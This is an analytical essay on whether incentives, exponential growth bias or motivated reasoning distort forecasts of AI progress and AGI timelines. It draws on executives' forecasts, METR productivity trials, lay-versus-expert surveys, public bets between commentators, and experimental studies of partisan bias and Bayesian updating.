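In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Fortune (2025) reported that technology leaders disagreed about the timing. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, so the forecast also promoted its product.

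The first deadline passed in September. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that made it into production. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published the following month, charitably read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic, and concluded that AI probably wasn't writing 90% of the code even there.

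By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's, according to Fortune (2026). Another Fortune (2026) article that week judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic but put AI's share of code at about 20–40% in most other businesses. It also misstated the deadline as six to nine months, which makes the forecast look better than it was. In March, a year after the forecast, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that 90% might well be right for all code, and if anything too low, though its writer had expected the forecast to look laughable.

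He added that much of this code belonged to programs that nobody would have written without AI. If people keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new software, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of their work.

Amodei's forecast was too early by several months for his own company and by longer for most others. The error suited Anthropic, as the incentive view predicts. But Anthropic's programmers were among the first to rely on AI coding tools, so a sincere forecaster who generalised from his own company could have made the same mistake. Anyone who expected AI to write only a small share of code by 2026 would have been much further off.

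Other executives' short-term forecasts also failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, marks as missed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It also marks as missed a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, though people could argue about what joining the workforce means. By September 2026 the site had graded five forecasts and found four wrong. This score doesn't measure how accurate executives usually are, because the site's editors pick the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and one of the four misses was a 2016 forecast about radiologists by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

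OpenAI did better with a date it set in autumn 2025, when it said it would have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. It reached the goal on time, according to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) described the agents' performance as still uneven. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

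An ambitious date from an AI company can therefore turn out to be right. But OpenAI chose what would count as an intern and could direct its staff to build one. No executive has that much control over when AI will match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, so success with the intern is only modest evidence about forecasts of AGI.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. A year or two hardly matters in a forecast for 2040, but it is several times longer than the window he gave for AI to write 90% of code. Patel also asked why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power if AGI is imminent. Spending is a useful check on sincerity, since an executive who privately expects AGI later than he announces should be reluctant to spend. But a sincere believer might also hold back, because a company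 that borrows heavily to be ready for AGI in 2027 could go bankrupt if it arrives in 2029.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

The incentive view would be more convincing if people close to AI were known to overrate it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. It reports a METR trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

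The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tasks they expected to take longer usually did, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than their work in general.

Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed it also took less time.

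Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, while the economists were mainly academics and doctoral students. If a stake in AI had caused the error, the economists should have been more accurate. The trial is good evidence that sincere people can overrate AI, even just after using it, but it does not support the claim that a financial stake makes them do so.

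The setting was also unusual, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, with high standards and many unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues warn that the same tools might well speed up work on a new or unfamiliar program.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the raw data, AI cut the original programmers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, but both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) explained in February why it didn't trust these figures. Some people had declined to take part, and 30–50% of the programmers who did had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour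 to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

Withholding tasks can hide part of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the other 80 falls to 12.5%.

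METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It could no longer properly measure the programmers with the highest expectations of AI. Such expectations had been wrong in the first trial, and METR could not tell whether they were right in the second.

Later estimates avoid this problem but have others. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He relied on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, about how much more value they created with AI.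 Asking about value captures useful work that people wouldn't have attempted without AI. But the answers are self-assessments, and participants' self-assessments in the first trial were off by 39 percentage points.

### Danger and dates

Critics of AI companies often make a related argument about warnings that AI is dangerous. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the AI industry has imposed. Others say the warnings advertise the product's power, distract from present harms, or encourage governments to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all these accounts are false.

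His first piece of evidence is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to people who left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Because he worked there until then, he is a better example of someone who gave up a position than of an outside expert.

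He also argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell AI, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone can think AGI will be dangerous and still expect it to be 50 years away. The survey figures Alexander quotes are about what AI might do, not when. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was decades later than Musk's.

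The people who resigned are somewhat more relevant to the question of when AGI will arrive, because any who still expect it early no longer have the same financial reward for doing so. The nonprofit workers Alexander mentioned in 2019 are also somewhat more relevant, though nonprofits have incentives too. For example, a think tank that advises on AI gets more attention if AI seems urgent.

Amodei's company didn't exist in 2013, so it can't have caused the worries he had then. But those worries don't show what year he expected AGI to arrive at the time, or whether his estimate changed once he had investors to persuade. They also fit a selection effect, since people who already believe that AI will be very powerful are more likely than most to start an AI company.

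## The view that bias runs against accepting rapid progress

The evening before Alpöge announced his proof, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

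Some people think this kind of surprise is typical, and that bias mostly makes people expect AGI too late. Exponential growth is hard to picture. Rapid progress could put people out of work or do worse harm, so they would rather not believe in it. Experts may lose more by raising a false alarm than by noticing too late, and well-known sceptics have positions to defend. If this view is right, a listener who discounts executives' forecasts because of the executives' incentives could end up further from the truth.

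### Growth that is hard to picture

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of five hours and the figure doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64

and reaches 320 hours, or eight 40-hour working weeks. Someone who saw it rise from five hours to ten in the first four months, and expected another five hours every four months, would predict only 35 hours. After eight months the two forecasts are still close, at 20 hours and 15, so early data would barely expose the mistake.

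A doubling time of four months is close to the recent pace. The post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 48-fold growth in two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or 13-fold growth in two years. A person can therefore calculate the growth correctly and still be far off by choosing the wrong trend.

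Meikle's doctoral dissertation in business administration, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), reports six studies of how Americans recruited online think about technological progress. He and his supervisor, Bonner, later published a journal version, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). In one study, 455 people imagined putting $1 in a bank and guessed, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six growth rates. At 10% a year, 61% of people guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50% a year, everyone guessed too low for 40 years. The right answer was about $11 million, and the median guess was about $135.

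The bias is clearly large when people rely on intuition. But anyone forecasting AI can use a calculator, as Meikle acknowledges. He gives the example of scientists who set out in 1990 to decode the human genome in 15 years, although they had decoded only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. They expected computers to speed up the work and finished in 13 years.

Doing the calculation doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated the long-run trend to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, raised that to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, was already about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from there, it would pass 60 hours by the end of the year. The forecast accounted for exponential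 growth and still seems to have been too low. It may be hard to find out by how much, because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

People may also have good reasons to expect slower progress than an exponential trend implies. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But METR notes that a curve that will later level off looks exponential at first. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

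METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems, so a trend in time horizons is not a trend in progress towards AGI. Meikle argues that a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver looks far from ready but is only one tripling away from human level. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, replies in effect that the final stage is always hard. He wrote in 2025 that self-driving cars could get around Menlo Park, California, a decade earlier but had yet to face a winter in Buffalo. Someone who gives a late date for AGI might be underestimating growth or might expect such an obstacle, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

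### Whether people expect AI too late

In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done so. By his account, computers had already done four of them, including beating a professional at poker. The median answers for these four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people answered "never". This may mean that people hadn't followed the news, not that they misunderstood exponential growth.

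One forecast does look too late. The median date for computers writing programs comparable to those humans write was 2030, and 15% of people said it would never happen. By January 2026, according to Cherny, AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code.

Meikle also expected lay people to give later dates than experts for human-level AI, but they gave earlier dates on both questions he used. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions that other researchers had already put to AI experts. One was about AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was about a computer that could pass for human in an hour of typed conversation, a version of the Turing test.

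| Median year given for | Lay people, 2017 | Experts, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does most professions: 50% chance | 2040 | 2045 |
| AI that does most professions: 90% chance | 2055 | 2075 |
| Passing the one-hour Turing test: 50% chance | 2030 | 2040 |
| Passing the one-hour Turing test: 90% chance | 2050 | 2075 |

The experts answered several years before the lay people did, and might have given different dates in 2017. Meikle also lacked the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. But many of the experts had attended conferences on AGI and were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers, so it is more surprising that lay people gave even earlier dates. People can evidently expect human-level AI fairly soon without knowing what AI can already do.

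A gap between lay and expert forecasts shows that lay people are wrong only if the experts are right. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell said probably not until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. The median answer from 100 online participants was 2055. Meikle took the gap as a sign that lay people would be surprised by how soon the cars came. But 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all of those miles, so the experts' forecasts may prove less accurate than the participants'.

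### Unwelcome conclusions

Three of Meikle's studies test whether people reject rapid progress because they dislike where it leads. In one, 802 people compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. They said which was more intelligent, estimated by what factor, and chose how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle then showed them how the two would compare after 50 years, given their answers. For instance, someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

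People rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 7. The average was 4.29 for those who compared computers with humans and 4.54 for those who compared them with chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the gap was wider, at 4.31 against 4.89. Meikle attributes the gap to people not wanting machines to surpass them.

The gap is small, about 0.16 standard deviations, and both averages lie above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people didn't reject the conclusion. The two groups also judged different statements, since someone who thinks computers are already far ahead of chimpanzees would have seen a different figure from someone who thinks they are far behind humans. Some people in the human group may not have read that computers would overtake us, because at 1% a year a computer that starts 100 times behind is still about 60 times behind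 after 50 years. And someone who thinks a thing is growing by 50% a year now can reasonably doubt that it will keep growing at that rate for half a century.

In another study, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions, including one that computers and robots would be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. One group read only the predictions. A second group read them with a pleasant consequence added, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and a third with an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 with no consequence, 4.15 with a pleasant one and 3.66 with an unpleasant one.

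This drop of half a point is the best evidence in the dissertation that unwelcome implications affect judgment. But unbiased people could produce the same drop. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will do most human tasks by 2060, and a 60% chance that this would cause mass unemployment. The chance of both is 30%, so this person should agree less with the longer statement even if their view of the date hasn't changed.

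The pleasant consequences also made the statements longer, but agreement didn't fall. Hope may have made up for the extra doubt, but some of the pleasant consequences were also much more certain to follow. If every car drives itself, people can obviously sleep or watch films during the trip. The unpleasant version of that prediction was that humans would no longer be allowed to drive, which would require a change in the law. A better experiment would describe the consequence first and then ask only for the probability of the technology by a given date.

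In Meikle's last study, 909 participants read that computers would either help people with a growing number of jobs or replace people in those jobs. They then rated their agreement with a prediction that this would extend to essentially all jobs by a certain year. Agreement was 4.09 when the result was prosperity and 3.48 when it was unemployment and poverty, though these are again different predictions. Meikle also expected an unpleasant outcome to worsen the effect of fast growth on people's answers, but found no significant evidence that it did.

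The ratings in that study are weak evidence of when people expect AI to do anything, because they changed little with the date. People rated a prediction for 2055, 2101 or 4516, depending on the growth rate they had read about. Anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516, so the later date should be much easier to accept. But average agreement was 3.63 for 2055 and 3.99 for 4516, a difference of about a third of a point for nearly 2,500 extra years.

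The participants earned between 10 and 30 cents, and Meikle didn't recruit them for any role in AI, so an executive or a minister could react quite differently. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews biases that might affect AI developers and policymakers, but it mostly describes possible effects and proposes experiments to test for them.

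### The cost of a false alarm

Experts may also state their views more cautiously than they hold them. Suppose a false alarm about early AGI would damage an expert's reputation four times as much as a failure to warn. If the expert gives early AGI a probability *p*, the expected damage is 4 × (1 − *p*) from warning and *p* from staying silent. Warning is better for the expert's reputation only when *p* is above 80%. An expert who thinks early AGI is 60% likely would therefore protect their reputation by saying nothing, and others might take the silence for doubt.

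This expert has weighed the evidence fairly and is only hiding the conclusion, much as a chief executive might exaggerate to investors. Other researchers could still make an honest mistake if they take the silence to mean that nobody serious expects AGI soon.

People who predict early AGI do face ridicule. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that such people have almost always been wrong and likens their methods to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction. Marcus warns that repeated false alarms could leave the public unprepared when AGI does arrive. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes an imaginary young researcher who hears two confident senior colleagues speak at a conference and then skips her own slides about human extinction because she fears looking foolish. One reader replied that they had found the arguments for an AI catastrophe convincing and had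 no coherent answer to them, but for a time didn't believe them because the conclusion "just sounded silly".

Both examples concern extinction rather than dates, and neither shows how common such self-censorship is. Alexander's suggested survey of uncomfortable opinions could help measure it. The pressure may also have changed since then. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that only "a particular kind of idiot" could deny what was happening. A researcher who reads that has some reason to keep quiet about doubts.

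### Changing the test after AI passes it

Aaronson accuses sceptics of playing a shell game. When AI does something they had said it couldn't do, they reply that nobody ever denied it and name something else that would really impress them. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem would be the time to panic. He includes himself among those who were wrong about AI, and asks readers to judge the news as they would have judged it back then. This test relies on people remembering, or guessing, what they would once have said, a problem that a written bet avoids.

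In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, then someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 about AI image generators, which at the time could not reliably follow complicated instructions. Vitor thought this failing was "AI-complete", meaning that fixing it would be as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed on five image descriptions, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI could correctly draw at least three of them, with ten attempts at each.

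In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recounts that he declared victory after only three months. Readers objected, and a team of professional data labellers judged that the AI had managed one picture out of five. In January 2024 the same team credited a newer model with two. In June 2025 ChatGPT drew all five, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won. His heading for the end of the account is a mocking farewell to the sceptics' last set of goalposts.

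Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered the skill of combining parts into a whole. He gave ChatGPT a new description, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He added that the five old descriptions had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data.

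The charge that Marcus changed his criteria fails in this case, because he had already set out this standard in June 2022. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he wrote that the question was whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether a later model could handle the same examples. In a passage from that year, which Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus also conceded that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. He took no part in the bet, and says he stayed out because an AI can memorise the answer to any known problem.

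His standard is very hard for an AI to meet. He looked for failures and found half a dozen in under an hour. A model that got 95% of such descriptions right would still fail about five times in 100, so a determined critic would always have failures to show. Alexander had the opposite problem, since five successes are weak evidence about descriptions nobody has tried. He admitted that ChatGPT still failed when he gave it a very hard description. The two men largely agree about what the model can do but disagree about whether to call it mastery.

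Bayes' rule can help check for a double standard. Suppose an AI with a general grasp of such scenes would pass a test 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a general grasp, and failing has a ratio of 1/7. A sceptic who counts the failure as evidence must also count the success. But if the AI may have trained on the test, one without a general grasp might pass 80% of the time, and the ratio for passing drops to about 1.1. Marcus's point about training data is therefore a legitimate reason to give the success less weight. Vitor's claim is harder to defend, because if the problem was as hard as human-level AI, ChatGPT should have been human-level AI by June 2025, which neither Alexander nor Marcus believed.

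Marcus has a position to defend. Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, calls him one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, and *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* quotes his Twitter profile, which read "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". But a reader of that post said that Marcus is willing to admit mistakes when people point them out without attacking him. Alexander made the clearest lapse in the story of the bet. He wanted to win, and he counted three pictures as correct where neutral judges counted one.

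The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder case for Marcus. In summer 2025 he wrote that talk of AGI risk would become relevant only if AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this except in menial work. In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large set of new proofs, Marcus (2026) conceded in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might rely on mathematics being easy to check and have no use elsewhere. He asked for its methods and failure rate. These are fair questions, and he had already distinguished checkable from uncheckable work in 2024, but he never said in 2025 that mathematics wouldn't count as evidence.

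Marcus has since committed himself more firmly than most people on either side. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between him and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on ten tasks for AI, with a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. The bet makes it hard for either of them to change the test later, but the odds are much better evidence of what Brundage believes than of what Marcus believes. Brundage should accept them only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding, whereas Marcus could accept them even if he thought the chance was 90%.

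## The view that disagreement can arise without bias

Brundage and Marcus could take opposite sides of their bet without either reasoning badly. On this view, many disagreements about AGI timelines come from honest differences in priors and likelihood ratios, so accusations of bias are often wrong.

Suppose two analysts both see a 30% chance of AGI by a set date, and then an AI gets a high score on a new benchmark. The first analyst thinks such a score had an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises her probability to 63%. The second thinks a high score was likely either way, because companies train their models for such tests. He puts the chances at 90% and 75%, a ratio of 1.2, which raises his probability to 34%. Their estimates now differ by 29 points, although both applied Bayes' rule to the same score from the same starting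 probability.

Their ratios depend on larger questions that one score can't settle. Sarma and colleagues list several, including whether current methods will keep working as companies scale them up and how quickly an advance in AI would spread through the economy. They think decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. The second analyst's reason is partly factual, and it implies that the AI should do worse on a test nobody could train for. If the AI does well on that test too and he dismisses the result for a new reason, he starts to look biased.

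### Trust in the source

Different levels of trust can have the same effect. Suppose both analysts agree that a genuine high score has a ratio of 4, but they hear about the score from the company that built the AI. The first trusts the announcement completely and puts the probability that AGI is near at 63%. The second thinks there is a 75% chance that the company would have found a way to announce a high score whatever its AI could do. For him, the announcement had a 95% chance of appearing if AGI is near (25% × 80% + 75%) and an 80% chance if it isn't (25% × 20% + 75%). The ratio is again about 1.2, and he ends up at 34%.

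The same reasoning applies when someone hears another person's forecast. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, use a standard model in which a person has a best guess, some uncertainty about it, and an opinion of how reliable the new information is. In the simplest version:

new guess = old guess + *w* × (reported value − old guess)

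*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *r*²)

Here *s* is the person's uncertainty about their own guess and *r* is the error they expect from the source. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2040, give or take ten years, and hears a laboratory leader predict 2030. If they think the leader's forecasts are also off by about ten years, *w* is 0.5 and their estimate moves to 2035. If they think the error is about 30 years, *w* is 0.1 and their estimate moves to 2039.

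A surprising claim can be a reason to doubt its source, as with the death penalty studies. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that this makes motivated reasoning hard to prove, since a biased person would also discard the claim.

Druckman and McGrath apply the argument to climate change. American Democrats tend to believe that human activity is a main cause of it, Republicans are much less likely to, and many researchers attribute this gap to motivated reasoning. But most of the evidence is also consistent with people wanting the truth and disagreeing about whom to believe. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have rejected the message because its conclusion was unwelcome or because they had little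 trust in climate scientists.

People who become less convinced of a claim after hearing someone assert it may still be reasoning without bias. If a listener thinks a speaker is well informed but wants to mislead, it makes sense to infer the opposite of what the speaker says. Someone might react this way to a company that announces AGI is close just before it asks investors for money.

Druckman and McGrath conclude only that there is little clear evidence about how common motivated reasoning is. They warn that fair reasoning can lead to false beliefs. People believe more in climate change on unusually warm days, and in one study a conspiracy video made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe in the scientific consensus. How to change someone's mind depends on why they reject a claim. A person who distrusts the source needs better evidence or a more credible messenger, but neither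 may help someone who doesn't want the claim to be true.

### Why motives and priors look alike

The political scientist Andrew Little has proved a general version of this point. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), he proposed a model in which people weigh how plausible a conclusion is against how much they want to reach it. His 2025 article *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* concerns the beliefs that such people report. The working paper behind it, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, states that every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with a different prior who would hold the same beliefs given any evidence.

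Suppose, as a simplified example, that the evidence so far justifies a 30% probability of AGI by a set date. A founder wants AGI to arrive by then, and this wish always triples the odds in the founder's mind, raising the estimate to about 56%. An unbiased colleague happens to start at 56%.

| Evidence | What it justifies from a 30% prior | Founder whose wish triples the odds | Unbiased colleague who starts at 56% |
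|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 56% | 56% |
| A result with a ratio of 2 | 46% | 72% | 72% |
| A result with a ratio of 1/2 | 18% | 39% | 39% |

The last two columns match because the extra factor of three has the same effect whether it comes from a wish or from earlier evidence. An observer who saw only the two people's stated probabilities could never tell which of them was biased, no matter how many results came in.

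The result depends on the model's assumption that a wish shifts belief by a fixed amount. A wish could instead distort how someone reads each new piece of evidence, as with the earlier reader who discounted unfavourable evidence and climbed from 30% to 93%. An observer who knew the true likelihood ratios could detect this bias. But nobody knows the true ratio for a benchmark score, so there the observer couldn't rule out an honest difference in judgment.

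The result also assumes that researchers can't observe motives or priors directly. As *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* explains, they often have only a proxy, such as a person's political party. In debates about AGI, the usual proxy is the person's employer. Someone who works at OpenAI may own shares that would rise if AGI came early, but may also have seen models that the company hasn't released. If OpenAI's staff respond more strongly to a new AI result than academics do, we can't tell whether the shares or the knowledge caused the difference.

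Little's working paper adds that showing a sceptic's beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' rule and some prior also isn't meaningful evidence that the sceptic is free of motivated reasoning. The equivalence therefore removes one common way of showing that disagreement about AGI is biased, but it doesn't support the view that the disagreement is unbiased.

### Experiments that separate motive from knowledge

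Researchers can get around the problem by giving people a motive without changing what they know. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree a test has to do this, but argues that earlier experiments on politics had not done it cleanly.

An early attempt, *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002), used Wason's card puzzle. The researchers gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told them whether they scored high or low. Each student then tested a randomly assigned claim about a group of monks and rabbis, either that all the low scorers had died early or that all the high scorers had. Four cards each represented one of these men, with his score on one side and whether he died early or late on the other, and the students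 chose two cards to turn over.

To test the claim that people of a certain type die early, students had to check a man of that type and the man who had died late. Among students whose own type was said to die early, 11 of 24 chose correctly, compared with two of the other 20. The same claim threatened some students and not others, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. The threatened students might just have concentrated harder, but Dawson and colleagues note that paying people for correct answers barely improves their performance on this puzzle.

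A motive to reject a claim can make people reason better. Dawson and colleagues suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. An investor who hopes for early AGI may therefore be good at finding flaws in a pessimistic study, but probably won't look as hard for flaws in an optimistic one.

In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) tested for this double standard in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged a study's methods before learning its results, and others judged the same methods afterwards. Celniker's 2022 dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, describes an experiment in which 466 online participants read about a study comparing murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. In eight pairs, the state with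 the death penalty had the lower rate. Participants rated details of the study, such as its sample size, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Among people who hadn't seen the results, support for the death penalty was unrelated to how they rated the quality of the methods. Among people who had seen them, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.26 points higher. That implies the strongest supporters and strongest opponents rated the same methods about 1.6 points apart. Across the experiments, the bias came mostly from people marking down unwelcome studies rather than marking up welcome ones.

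Critics reply that a surprising study probably does have something wrong with it. Celniker answers that people who use this rule while uncertain create a "closed circuit", because they mark down the studies that could correct them. He also chose questions about matters such as sample size, where the critics' argument is weaker. A person can reasonably suspect a hidden error after a surprising result, but the result doesn't change the fact that the sample was ten pairs of states.

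The experiments are better evidence of a double standard than of its cause. Celniker and Ditto measured both what people wanted to be true and what they expected to be true, and found that each had its own biasing effect. But in the death penalty experiment, support for the policy was closely correlated with the belief that it worked (0.72), which can make their effects hard to separate statistically.

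Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this difficulty by assigning loyalties at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave Americans a fake personality test and put them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

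Across two experiments with 1,411 people, the teams didn't differ in what they already knew, but people needed less convincing to accept statements that favored their own team. The effect was small, according to the essay on AI risk theory. But people had formed these loyalties only minutes earlier and gained nothing from them, so this is the cleanest evidence of the three that motive alone can bias judgment. We can't infer from this how much stronger the effect is for someone with a career and a fortune at stake.

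### Arguing for a side

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for bias by checking whether people reach different conclusions when they learn which side they are on before reading the evidence instead of after. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. If one piece of evidence doubles the odds of a claim and another halves them, the odds end up the same whichever comes first. If the conclusions do differ, loyalty to a side has probably changed how people read the evidence.

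In their first study, participants learned that members of their own party or the other party supported a real American ballot proposition, either before or after seeing reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party affected how they meant to vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but the order made no difference. Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely think their party tends to support better policies should respond to its endorsement, though many researchers would have taken such a strong response as a sign of bias.

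In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue may matter more than party loyalty, and suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

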